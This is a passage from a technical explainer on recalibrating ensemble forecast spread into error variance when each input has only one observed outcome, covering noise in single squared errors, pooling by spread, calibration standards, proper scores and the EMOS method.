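# Recalibrating the variance of ensemble predictions when each input has only one observed outcome

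## Why one outcome cannot reveal a variance

An ensemble is a set of predictions, called members, for the same quantity. Weather centres produce one by running a forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and machine-learning engineers produce one by training several neural networks on the same task. Users usually take the average of the members as the forecast, and they often use the scatter among the members to estimate how wrong that average is likely to be, with wider scatter suggesting a larger error.

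The scatter of an ensemble's predictions is often the wrong size. Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues write in *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble* that most weather ensembles, for instance, vary less than their errors do. Recalibration corrects the scatter using past forecasts and their outcomes. But each past forecast has only one observed outcome, and therefore one error, while a variance describes a whole population of errors.

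### Members, spread and error

A standard example is the air temperature two metres above the ground at London's Heathrow airport, which Palmer, Buizza and colleagues, in *Ensemble prediction*, use to introduce the ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five members put tomorrow's noon temperature at 13.5, 14.5, 15.0, 15.5 and 16.5 degrees. The number of members, M, is 5 and the ensemble mean is 15.0. The spread, written S², is the sample variance of the members around their mean:

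S² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (M − 1) = 5/4 = 1.25 squared degrees.

The next day the thermometer reads 17.0. The error e is the outcome minus the ensemble mean, here 2.0 degrees, and its square is 4.0. The spread and the error form one spread-error pair, and a forecaster with an archive has N such pairs.

The spread should match the error variance, which is the variance e would have if the same day could be replayed many times from the same starting information. Nobody can replay a day, so nobody can observe this variance. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, Leutbecher considers the ideal case, where the members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution, and shows that the expected squared error is (1 + 1/M) times that distribution's variance. The factor exceeds 1 because the mean of M members differs slightly from the distribution's mean. With five members the factor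 is 1.2, so a spread of 1.25 corresponds to an error variance of about 1.5. With 50 members it is 1.02 and hardly matters. Real ensembles depart from this ideal for other reasons, including sources of error that the members do not represent, such as thermometer noise.

### The noise of a single squared error

The squared error at Heathrow was more than three times the spread, but one error cannot show whether the spread was too small. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, a miss of two degrees or more happens about one day in ten when the error variance is 1.5, and about one day in three when it is 4. A 95% confidence interval for the error variance, computed from this one error, runs from 0.8 to roughly 4,070 squared degrees. The upper end corresponds to a forecast that typically misses by 64 degrees.

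The interval is so wide because a single squared Gaussian error is a noisy estimate of the variance. Write the error as e = σz, where σ² is the error variance and z is a standard Gaussian variable. Then e² = σ²z², and z² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared error therefore equals σ² on average, but its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times its mean. Its distribution is also very lopsided, with about a quarter of squared errors below a tenth of the true variance, 68% below the variance itself, and one in twenty at least 3.84 times the variance.

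A small error after a large predicted spread is not evidence against the forecast. A small predicted uncertainty should go with a small error, but a small error can occur with any predicted uncertainty (Pernot, 2023, *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*). Even when forecasts are perfectly reliable, the error at a given spread varies considerably (Van Schaeybroeck, 2015, *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*).

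Adding ensemble members does not reveal the true variance. With fifty members, we can estimate the variance of the ensemble's own distribution to within about 20%, but there is still only one observed temperature. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) make the same point in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* about the strictest definition of reliability, which requires the forecast distribution to equal the true one on every occasion. This definition is useful in theory but untestable in practice, because one outcome does not determine the distribution it came from.

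What does help is more errors with the same variance. The average of N independent squared errors still has mean σ², and its standard deviation shrinks to σ²√(2/N). The relative error of the estimate is √(2/N): 20% for 50 errors and 10% for 200. Getting to 5% takes 800 errors, and 1% takes 20,000. (For the standard deviation, in degrees instead of squared degrees, these percentages roughly halve.)

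These figures are optimistic. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so 200 consecutive days contain less information than 200 independent ones. Heavy tails are a bigger problem. In general, the relative error is √((κ − 1)/N), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. A Gaussian has κ = 3, which recovers √(2/N). A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian on a plot but has κ = 9. This doubles the relative error, so 200 cases give only the precision of 50 Gaussian ones. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) identifies this sensitivity of mean squares to tails and outliers as a main reason common calibration statistics are unreliable on real machine-learning data.

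### Why past cases must be pooled

Ideally, 200 errors with the same variance would come from 200 past days just like tomorrow. Satterfield and Bishop (2013), in *Hidden Error Variance Theory*, call the error variance hidden because chaos makes past forecasts for such days hard to find. Most machine-learning data has the same problem, since an image or a molecule usually appears only once.

When outcomes are either 0 or 1, no statistical method can do without similar cases, however large the archive. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows this by considering intervals for the probability that a new input produces a 1. Such an interval must contain the true probability with a chance of, say, 90%, whatever process generated the data. Barber proved that if inputs never repeat exactly, any interval with this guarantee must also contain the outcome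 itself, the 0 or the 1, at least 90% of the time. So even if the true probability is 0.5 for every input, the interval must reach 0 or 1 very often, and the lower bound on its average length does not depend on the number of cases.

When each input occurs only once, a second explanation always fits the data. For example, every outcome could be a fair coin flip, or each input could have a fixed outcome, with half of them 0 and half 1, scattered without any pattern. Both produce the same kind of data, so a method that must be valid in both cases cannot conclude that each input has a 0.5 probability of a 1.

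Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, extended the analysis to outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1 and found the threshold at which the difficulty begins. Suppose there are K equally likely inputs and n past cases. If K is much larger than n², the past cases almost certainly include no repeated inputs, and no valid interval for the average outcome at an input can shrink towards zero length. Intervals can shrink if K is much smaller than n², and the best achievable length then scales as K^(1/4)/n^(1/2). The threshold is n² because n cases form about n²/2 pairs, each of which might share an input. Intervals can shrink even when K is well above n and most inputs have never occurred, because the few that occurred twice carry enough information.

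The theorem concerns averages, but it also applies to error variances, because the squared error, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, can be used as the outcome. Its average at a given input is then the expected squared error there. For ten years of daily forecasts, n² is about 13 million, and the atmosphere has far more distinguishable states than that.

A second outcome for the same input can distinguish cases that look identical with only one. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, both cases show a 50–50 split. If two doctors independently label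 each scan, they will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear-cut ones. For many quantities, no second label exists. The paper gives the example of a patient's health outcome, which occurs only once.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) derives what a correct variance means for numerical predictions when each input has only one outcome. It is an average over all the inputs that the model treats alike, equal to the mean of their true variances plus the variance of their true means. Suppose that the forecast runs one degree too warm on half of the days in a group and one degree too cold on the other half, and that replaying any one day would give a variance of 0.5. The pooled variance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the same as in a group with no such offsets and a replay variance of 1.5. Two independent outcomes per day would distinguish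 the groups, because the covariance between the two outcomes would be 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. A recalibrated variance can therefore be exactly right for a group of inputs and still differ from the error variance of every input in it. The group's variance is often good enough for someone who only wants to know how far off the forecast may be, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether a better model would reduce the error.

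Every practical method gets around this impossibility by assuming that some inputs behave alike. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a calibration method for ensembles of classifiers, notes that typical models infer noise when labels vary among almost identical inputs, and that this is reasonable if the true distribution of outcomes differs little between those inputs. Recalibrating the spread instead treats two inputs as alike when their ensembles have similar spread, however different the inputs are otherwise. For example, a foggy November morning and a thundery July afternoon count as the same case if both have S² = 1.25.

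### The general recipe

Kolczynski and colleagues explicitly assume that the relation between spread and error variance is constant within a sample. Errors from cases with similar spread then come from similar distributions, so their variance can replace the variance over many replays of one case. They sort spread-error pairs (100,000 in a simulation) by spread, divide them into bins of 1,000, and compute the mean spread and the variance of the errors in each bin. By the √(2/N) rule, each error variance is accurate to about 4.5%. They then fit a straight line through the bins and use it to estimate the error variance of a new forecast from its S².

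The line is one example of a recalibration map, a function fitted on past pairs that turns a spread into an estimated error variance, written v below. The simplest map multiplies every spread by the same factor a, so v = aS². *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) fits a factor of this kind to the standard deviations that a neural network predicts. If the errors are Gaussian, the best value of a is the average of e²/S² over the pairs. If that average is 2, the Heathrow variance rises from 1.25 to 2.5. Levi and colleagues fit the factor on a separate calibration set of pairs not used in training, because a network's errors on its own training data are too small and would hide its overconfidence.

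A more flexible map weakens the assumption but leaves fewer errors for estimating each part of the map. Splitting 10,000 pairs into 50 bins puts 200 errors in each, enough to estimate a variance to 10%. With 1,000 bins, each has only 10 errors, and the variance can be estimated only to 45%. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) considers the extreme case of one scaling factor per pair. Each corrected standard deviation then equals the absolute error of its pair, so the fit is perfect but useless for new inputs.

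### Three standards for a corrected variance

*Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) distinguishes three senses in which a corrected variance can be right, some stronger than others. All three can be tested with one outcome per input because each compares averages over many inputs.

Average calibration requires the average predicted variance to match the average squared error over all inputs. Consistency requires these averages to match among inputs with the same predicted variance, so where the predicted variance is 3, the squared errors should average 3. Adaptivity requires them to match among inputs that share a feature, such as the season or the mass of a molecule.

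Suppose a forecaster predicts a variance of 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half, while the true error variance is 2 every day. The mean predicted variance and the mean squared error are both 2, so average calibration holds. Consistency fails because squared errors average 2 both on days with a predicted variance of 1 and on days with a predicted variance of 3. Predicting 2 every day would be better. If the true error variance were instead 3 in winter and 1 in summer, a constant prediction of 2 would still be consistent, because the only predicted value matches the average squared error. It would fail adaptivity, however, because it would be too low in winter and too high in summer.

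A stricter version of the average test divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, squares the ratio and checks whether the mean of the squares is 1. In the example with 1 and 3, it gives (2/1 + 2/3)/2 = 1.33 and detects the problem. In the *Validation* primer, Pernot built artificial sets of 5,000 errors. When he shuffled correct uncertainties at random among the cases, the average test still passed, with a ratio of error variance to mean predicted variance of 0.98, but the stricter statistic was 53.8. The stricter test can also miss problems. When he replaced the uncertainties with a nearly constant value plus 10% random jitter, both tests passed, at 0.97 and 1.02, although the remaining variation in the uncertainties was noise.

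The gap between the standards also appears in real data. Pernot examined 13,885 predicted atomisation energies (the energy needed to break a molecule into its atoms) whose uncertainties had already been recalibrated. The stricter average was 0.96, and it stayed close to 1 across most of the range of predicted uncertainty. But the uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main cluster at 125 to 130 daltons, and slightly too small for heavier ones. A recalibration map that uses only the spread cannot correct this, because it treats a light and a heavy molecule with equal spread identically. Weather centres still often tune their ensembles on the average match alone, and Dirkson and Buehner show that this match can hold even when the members vary more or less over the long run than the real weather does.

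### Coverage, likelihood and the CRPS

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. If errors are Gaussian, 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the mean, and 95% within 1.96. Coverage is easy to explain, but like any overall average, it can be right even when the individual predictions are wrong. Levi and colleagues construct a forecaster that draws the width of each predicted distribution at random, without regard to the input, and achieves exactly the right coverage at every level.

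The Gaussian negative log-likelihood scores a predicted variance against a single error:

NLL = ½ [ln(2πv) + e²/v].

Lower scores are better. The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the first term stops the forecaster from avoiding that penalty by predicting a huge variance.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome y. If F(x) is the predicted probability of a value no greater than x, then

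CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. An equivalent form is easier to compute for an ensemble: the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random. At Heathrow that is 2.00 − 0.56 = 1.44 degrees. The score has the units of the forecast, and for a single-valued prediction it reduces to the absolute error. A huge miss raises it in proportion to the error, where the NLL grows with the square, so a few outliers dominate it less.

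Both are proper scores. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a score as proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution cannot expect to do better by announcing a different one. A proper score can be computed from a forecast and one outcome, without knowing the true distribution. For a single error e, the NLL is lowest at v = e², the useless answer from before. But the NLL depends on the error only through e², which averages σ² over replays. Each score is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the expected score, ½[ln(2πv) + σ²/v], which is lowest at v = σ².

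Proper scores also require pooling because the score from a single outcome is noisy, but the pooled cases can have different variances. With σ² = 1.5, predicting half the true variance raises expected NLL by 0.15. The daily difference in score between this forecast and one with the correct variance has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it takes about 85 independent days for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

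Waghmare and Ziegel also show that a strictly proper score, averaged over random inputs, is lowest when the forecast equals the distribution of outcomes given the information the forecast uses. If that information is only the spread, minimizing the NLL sets the variance to the average squared error among inputs with that spread. This gives consistency but does not guarantee adaptivity. The result assumes unlimited data and a map flexible enough to reach the optimum. When the optimum is not reached, the choice of score matters, because two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, no matter how much data the archive contains.

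## Grouping weather forecasts by spread, 1987 to 2007

In the early years of ensemble forecasting, weather forecasters paired each day's spread with that day's single error and calculated the correlation between the two over many days. They expected an informative spread to be large when the error was large. The correlations were usually low, and some researchers concluded that the spread was a poor guide to the error. Later work showed that even an ideal ensemble would produce low correlations, and forecasters began to compare the spread with the variance of a group of errors instead.

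### Low correlations

Kalnay and Dalcher (1987), in *Forecasting Forecast Skill*, studied one month of forecasts and found that the scatter among them predicted their quality rather poorly over the whole Northern Hemisphere but very well within smaller regions. They explained that an area as large as the hemisphere usually contains both excellent and poor forecasts, so one score for all of it does not show the difference.

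*Predicting regional forecast skill using single and ensemble forecast techniques* reports a correlation of 0.40 between the spread among several weather centres' forecasts and the forecast error, over five months of daily 36-hour forecasts. A regression on the initial weather analysis and the forecast itself, without an ensemble, reached 0.58. Adding the spread and a measure of persistence raised the correlation to 0.71, so the spread had some value as one predictor among several. The US National Meteorological Center used spread in this way from 1990. It predicted forecast quality from the agreement among centres, the persistence of the forecast and the size of the weather anomalies, using a regression trained on 60 days of data (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993, *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC*).

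Kolczynski and colleagues list Murphy (1988), Barker (1991) and Buizza (1997) among the studies that generally found an unacceptably low correlation. Barker's study assumed a perfect forecast model, so model errors could not explain its result. In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass reviewed studies on subjects ranging from tropical cyclone tracks to thunderstorm rain and found that correlations generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

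A 50-member ensemble from the European Centre did no better. Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, examined its forecasts for North America in 2004. One of the variables was the 500 hPa geopotential, which measures the height at which air pressure falls to about half its surface value. Four days ahead, the correlation between the standard deviation of the members and the absolute error was 0.43. (Roulston used the error of the ensemble's one unperturbed forecast instead of the error of the ensemble mean.)

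### The ceiling on the correlation

*Global and Local Skill Forecasts* (Houtekamer, 1993) uses a two-parameter stochastic model to describe how error distributions vary. For each day, the model draws a true standard deviation σ from a lognormal distribution. One parameter sets the typical size of σ, and the other, β, is the standard deviation of ln σ, which measures how much predictability changes from day to day. The model then draws the day's error from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, so even an ideal forecaster, who knows σ exactly, cannot know the error in advance.

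The resulting limit on the correlation is easiest to derive for variances. Let V be the true error variance, with mean μ and standard deviation cμ across inputs, so that c² is its relative variance. Suppose that the spread equals V exactly. The squared error is then Vz², where z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of V. Because z² has mean 1 and z⁴ has mean 3,

Cov(V, Vz²) = E[V²] − μ² = c²μ²

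Var(Vz²) = 3E[V²] − μ² = (2 + 3c²)μ².

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = c/√(2 + 3c²) = 1/√(3 + 2/c²).

If the standard deviation of the error variance is half its mean (c = 0.5), even a perfect spread has a correlation of only 0.30 with the squared error. The correlation rises to 0.45 at c = 1 and never exceeds 1/√3, or 0.58, however much predictability varies. If predictability is the same every day, the correlation is zero or undefined, even though the forecaster knows the error variance exactly.

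Correlating σ with the absolute error gives slightly different numbers. In the lognormal model, the same steps lead to

ρ² = (2/π)(1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²)),

so ρ approaches √(2/π), about 0.80, as β grows. Grimit and Mass give 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical range of β in real ensembles, which puts the ceiling between 0.36 and 0.53. Roulston's 0.43 is what a perfect ensemble would produce with β = 0.37. This does not prove that the European Centre's ensemble was perfect, since a flawed ensemble could have the same correlation if predictability varied more. But 0.43 is no reason to dismiss it.

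The model also predicts that the correlation should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) argued this in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* and found the geographical pattern in operational US forecasts. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes a simplified atmospheric model run for 21 winters to map the variation over a longer period. In that run, the spread of three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic.

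Some of the reported correlations are higher than this ceiling for typical values of β. One possible reason is that a score for a region averages errors from many places, which removes some of the noise. If k independent errors share the same variance V, the ceiling on the correlation between V and their mean square is

ρ = 1/√(1 + (2/k)(1 + 1/c²)).

With c = 0.5, it rises from 0.30 for one error to 0.71 for ten and 0.995 for a thousand, although the spread is equally good in all three cases.

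The correlation also cannot show whether an ensemble's spread is the right size or needs recalibrating, because multiplying every spread by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, concluded that the correlation is not a useful measure of the information in the spread and discussed alternatives.

### Comparing the spread with a group of errors

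Wang and Bishop (2003), in *A comparison of breeding and ensemble transform Kalman filter ensemble forecast schemes*, introduced new ways to measure how precisely an ensemble estimates the error variance. Wang, Bishop and Julier describe the 2003 paper's grouping method in *A Comparison of an Ensemble of Positive/Negative Pairs and a Centered Spherical Simplex Ensemble*. They collected one-day wind forecasts for all mid-latitude balloon stations over the summer of 2000, sorted them by ensemble variance, divided them into bins with equal numbers of forecasts, and compared the average ensemble variance in each bin with the average squared error.

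Grimit and Mass propose grouping forecasts by spread as one way around the problem that each forecast yields only a single error. Grimit's 2004 thesis, *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, defines the relation between spread and error as perfect when the ensemble variance equals the error variance in every class of spread. Pernot calls this standard "consistency". Kolczynski and colleagues report that Grimit and Mass, in their 2007 article, found a strong linear relation between spread and error variance in an idealised ensemble.

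Roulston also grouped forecasts, but averaged the absolute errors in each group instead of computing their variance. Plotted individually, the forecasts formed a scattered cloud with a correlation of 0.43. After Roulston sorted them by spread and averaged them in blocks of 1,000, the points fell nearly on a straight line. For Gaussian errors, the mean absolute error is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the ideal line has a slope of about 0.80. A forecaster who expected a slope of 1 would wrongly conclude that the ensemble's spread was too large.

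To use grouping for recalibration, a forecaster can proceed as follows:

1. Remove any constant bias from the past forecasts, and record the spread S² and error e for each.
2. Sort the spread-error pairs from the smallest S² to the largest.
3. Cut the sorted list into bins with equal numbers of pairs.
4. Average S² in each bin, and compute the variance of the errors in the same bin.
5. For a new forecast, find the bin that contains its S² and use that bin's error variance.

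The bins then form a lookup table, a recalibration map with one step per bin. Here is an invented example with 12 pairs and three bins. The errors average slightly above zero in every bin (0.1, 0.2 and 0.15), so the table uses the mean squared error, which treats the error distribution as centred on zero.

| Bin | Spreads S² | Errors e | Mean S² | Mean e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6, −1.4, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
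| 2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | −0.2, 2.2, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 4.1 | 0.4, −3.0, 2.2, 1.0 | 2.75 | 3.75 |

Over the 12 pairs, the correlation between S² and e² is only 0.30, and the day with the largest spread had a smaller error than several others. But the bin averages of S² and e² rise together, and the errors in every bin are larger than the spreads imply. The Heathrow forecast, with S² = 1.25, is in bin 2, so its corrected variance is 1.90. With only four errors per bin, each value in the last column has a relative error of about 70%, so a real table needs far more data. Later methods smooth the table by fitting a line through the bin values, and machine-learning researchers use a closely related method called bin-wise variance scaling.

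### Testing the grouped errors as forecasts

Grimit and Mass tested whether grouped errors are useful for forecasting the next error. They used all the past errors in a bin as the predicted distribution and compared its CRPS with that of a single distribution containing every past error. Their preliminary test used 10,000 simulated forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble, with β = 0.5. Grouping by variance improved the score by 3.1%, and using the ensemble's own distribution improved it by 6.0%. Grimit's thesis later found the two approaches nearly equal for ideal ensembles. In either case, the gain over ignoring the spread was modest, because predictability varied too little for a single distribution to do badly.

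The ranking reversed for real ensembles. In the thesis, Grimit used 361 cases from a University of Washington ensemble that forecast winds and temperatures near the ground. Grouping errors by spread gave better forecasts than the ensemble's own distribution, which was biased and uncalibrated. The advantage shrinks as the ensemble improves.

The simulations also address an older doubt about using variance to measure spread. Some researchers had proposed dividing the possible outcomes into categories and counting the ensemble members in the most popular one. Grimit and Mass found that this count was worse than variance for predicting the size of an error, with a CRPS gain of 1.2%, but much better for predicting whether the outcome would fall in the same category as the forecast. Variance is therefore the better measure for users who care about the size of the error.

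### Choosing the number of bins

Small bins give noisy variance estimates, while large bins combine forecasts with quite different error variances. Wang and colleagues drew their curves with four bins and again with 32. The 32-bin curves were noisier, and for one-day forecasts the noise increased more for one of their two ensembles than for the other. Both ensembles had the same number of pairs per bin, so noise in individual squared errors should affect them about equally. Wang and colleagues took the extra noise as a sign that the noisier ensemble's variance was less accurate.

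A simple case shows how to balance the two problems. Suppose the true error variance is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, the spread ranks forecasts correctly, and there are N independent pairs in B bins. Assigning every forecast in a bin the bin's average variance adds a mean squared error of 1/(3B²) to the estimated variance. Noise in the squared errors adds about 8.7B/N. The total is smallest when B³ is about N/13.

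For 10,000 pairs, this gives nine bins of about 1,100 pairs each, and the typical error of the estimated variance is 5% to 6% of its mean. The error rises to about 10% with 50 bins, mostly from noise, and to about 15% with two bins, mostly because the bins are too coarse. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of N, so an archive eight times as large needs only twice as many bins.

### Extreme spreads

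The highest bin is a particular problem because very large spreads are rare and far apart. In the example, bin 1 covers spreads from 0.4 to 0.9, but bin 3 covers 1.8 to 4.1. A new forecast with a spread of 6.0 would also receive bin 3's variance of 3.75. This is less than its uncorrected spread, although the other evidence suggests that the spreads are too small.

Sorting by spread also distorts both ends of the table. Roulston notes that an ensemble's spread can be smaller or larger than that of the distribution its members are drawn from. Underestimates tend to collect in the lowest bins and overestimates in the highest, so even an ideal ensemble can appear too confident at the low end and too cautious at the high end.

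Whitaker and Loughe argue that the spread best predicts forecast quality when it is very large or very small compared with its usual value, and Grimit and Mass found the largest gains in these cases in their simulations. When the spread is near its average, the errors in that group look much like the errors of all forecasts. Whitaker and Loughe also discuss how many past forecasts are needed to decide what counts as extreme at a given location. A wider top bin would contain more forecasts, but it would mix the extreme days with more ordinary ones.

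### Errors that are not independent

Forecast errors tend to be similar at nearby places and on consecutive days. If a storm arrives later than predicted, the forecast is wrong at hundreds of gridpoints for the same reason. Neighbouring gridpoints often have similar spreads too, so sorting by spread can put many nearly identical errors in one bin.

Suppose that a bin of N errors consists of clusters of m neighbours and that any two errors in a cluster have correlation r. For Gaussian errors, the correlation between their squares is r², and the effective number of independent errors is

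N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r²).

With 1,000 errors in clusters of ten and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is only 148, so the relative error of the bin's variance is about 12% instead of 4.5%. Adding more days reduces this error, but adding more gridpoints from the same days may barely change it.

Roulston's four-day forecasts covered 2,911 gridpoints on 322 days, or about 937,000 forecasts. To estimate uncertainty, Roulston resampled the data in blocks spanning 15 degrees of latitude, 15 degrees of longitude and five days, which keeps related errors together. A full block contains 1,125 forecasts, so the archive is equivalent to about 830 full blocks. The effective number of independent errors lies between 830 and 937,000, and a forecaster who assumed that all the errors were independent would choose far too many bins.

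### Different forecasts with the same spread

Grouping by spread can also combine places that differ in other ways. Some locations always have larger errors than others, and a spread that reflects only this difference will look informative when a forecaster pools all locations. Roulston checked for this by analysing each gridpoint separately. For four-day temperature forecasts, the spread explained 14.7% of the variation in absolute error across all places and days, but on average only 10.8% of the variation over time at a single gridpoint. Most of the spread's information was therefore about day-to-day changes.

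Roulston also predicted the temperature error from the average error at the same gridpoint over the 30 most recent forecasts with known outcomes, and how sharply the forecast temperature changed between neighbouring places. Combining both predictors with the spread raised the explained variation from 14.7% to 20.7%. Two forecasts with the same spread can therefore have different expected errors, but a table based only on spread gives them the same variance.

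More data does not solve this problem. Hodyss, Campbell and Whitaker (2016), in *Observation-Dependent Posterior Inflation for the Ensemble Kalman Filter*, simulated a million cases of a method that updates a forecast with a new observation. When they sorted the cases into ten bins by predicted variance, the predicted variance matched the mean squared error perfectly. When they sorted the same cases by the difference between the new observation and the earlier forecast, the squared error changed strongly with this difference while the predicted variance stayed flat.

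## Fitting a line from ensemble variance to error variance, 2005 to 2011

A table of bins needs a separate variance estimate for each bin, and it gives the same estimate for every spread beyond the last bin. If the error variance rises linearly with the spread, a forecaster can replace the table with an intercept and a slope. Meteorologists developed two ways to find these numbers, one that fits the line to individual outcomes and another that fits it to bin averages.

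### Ensemble model output statistics

In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed the first method, known as EMOS. Its name comes from model output statistics, the regressions that forecasters had long used to correct single forecasts. EMOS predicts the outcome Y from the members X₁ to X_M with a Gaussian distribution:

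Y ~ N(a + b₁X₁ + … + b_M X_M, c + dS²), with c ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0.

The first part is the corrected forecast. The constant a removes bias, and each weight b reflects how useful a member was in the training data, given the other members. EMOS measures errors from this corrected forecast instead of the plain ensemble mean.

The second part is the recalibration map, which predicts the error variance as c plus d times the ensemble variance. A forecast whose members agree perfectly therefore still has a predicted variance of c. The map multiplies every ensemble variance by d when c is zero, and gives every forecast the same variance c when d is zero, as in ordinary linear regression.

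When the training errors are unrelated to the spread, a positive d would worsen the fit by making the predicted variance change with the spread. The fitted d is therefore close to zero and EMOS predicts a nearly constant variance, so a forecaster does not have to decide beforehand whether the spread is informative.

Separate weights make sense only if the members differ in some lasting way, for example because they come from different weather centres. If the members are interchangeable, the predictive mean becomes a + bx̄, where x̄ is the ensemble mean.

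### Fitting a variance to single outcomes

The fit has to find c and d without ever observing an error variance. The simplest approach is least squares on the squared errors, which minimises

Σ(eᵢ² − c − dSᵢ²)².

This works on average because e² has mean σ². But the variance of e² is 2σ⁴ for Gaussian errors, so e² is noisiest on the days with the largest error variance, and least squares gives those days the same weight as the others. The penalty also grows with the fourth power of the error, so one bad forecast on a day with a large spread can tilt the fitted line.

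Maximum likelihood minimises the total NLL instead. The derivative of the NLL with respect to the predicted variance v is (v − e²)/(2v²), so the gap between v and e² counts for less when v is large. A day with v = 4 has one-sixteenth of the weight of a day with v = 1. If the errors are Gaussian, these weights are inversely proportional to the variance of the squared errors. An outlier still has a strong effect because the NLL grows with the square of the standardised error z = e/√v.

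Gneiting and colleagues introduced a third approach, minimum CRPS estimation. For a Gaussian forecast, the CRPS has an explicit formula:

CRPS = √v [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. For large errors, this grows only linearly in z. There is no formula for the best coefficients, so a computer searches for them numerically, and the result can depend on where the search starts.

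The effect of an outlier is easiest to see when the forecaster fits a single constant variance v. Maximum likelihood sets v so that the average of z², the squared standardized error, is 1. Minimizing the average CRPS instead sets v so that the average of φ(z) is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282. An outlier can raise the average of z² without limit, but φ(z) is nearly zero for any large error, so an error of ten standard deviations has almost the same influence on the CRPS fit as one of five.

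Suppose that 99 errors match a Gaussian with a variance of 1, and one more error is 6. Maximum likelihood gives a variance of 1.35, and minimum CRPS gives 1.04. If the last error is 10 instead, maximum likelihood gives 1.99, while minimum CRPS still gives 1.04. Least squares gives the same answers as maximum likelihood here, because both reduce to the mean squared error when the variance is constant. The smaller estimate is better if the outlier came from a broken thermometer, but less clearly so if it came from a real storm that the forecast missed.

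### The test in the Pacific Northwest

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure and surface temperature from the University of Washington ensemble. Its five members used the same weather model but started from the analyses of different weather centres. The ensemble ran on 102 days between January and June 2000. Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients for each forecast in a 39-day test period on the 40 most recent days with data.

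Over the six months, the correlation between the spread and the squared error of the pressure forecasts was 0.33. Even a perfect spread would give a correlation close to this if the standard deviation of the error variance were about half its mean. Averaging over the region each day raised the correlation to 0.52.

The range of five members should contain the outcome two-thirds of the time, so it was compared with the central 66.7% interval from EMOS. The CRPS is in millibars for pressure and degrees for temperature.

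| Forecast | Pressure: coverage | Pressure: CRPS | Temperature: coverage | Temperature: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 1.61 | 28.7% | 2.07 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 40.7% | 1.66 | 31.1% | 1.89 |
| EMOS | 65.9% | 1.39 | 68.6% | 1.61 |

EMOS lowered the CRPS for pressure by 16% compared with the bias-corrected ensemble, and its coverage was close to the target for both variables. Correcting the bias of each member separately made the pressure ensemble's coverage worse, because it pulled the members closer together.

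This improvement came mainly from a better mean and a constant variance of the right size, rather than from changes in the spread. For pressure, the fitted d was negligible on most test days, so EMOS gave almost every forecast on a given day the same variance.

In one forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, but the EMOS interval ran only from 1007.3 to 1011.9. In the 40 training days before that forecast, the correlation between spread and squared error was only 0.11. The fit gave c = 5.74 and d = 0.00, so the unusual disagreement among the members did not widen the interval. The observed pressure fell inside the EMOS interval, but one outcome cannot show whether leaving out the disagreement was right.

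The choice of members also affected d. Several members were so similar that the regression gave some of them negative weights. In a variant called EMOS⁺, Gneiting and colleagues removed the members with negative weights and recalculated the spread from the rest. The forecasts were equally good, but d for pressure was now mostly above zero. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that near-duplicate members can hide a relation between spread and error.

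### Likelihood or CRPS

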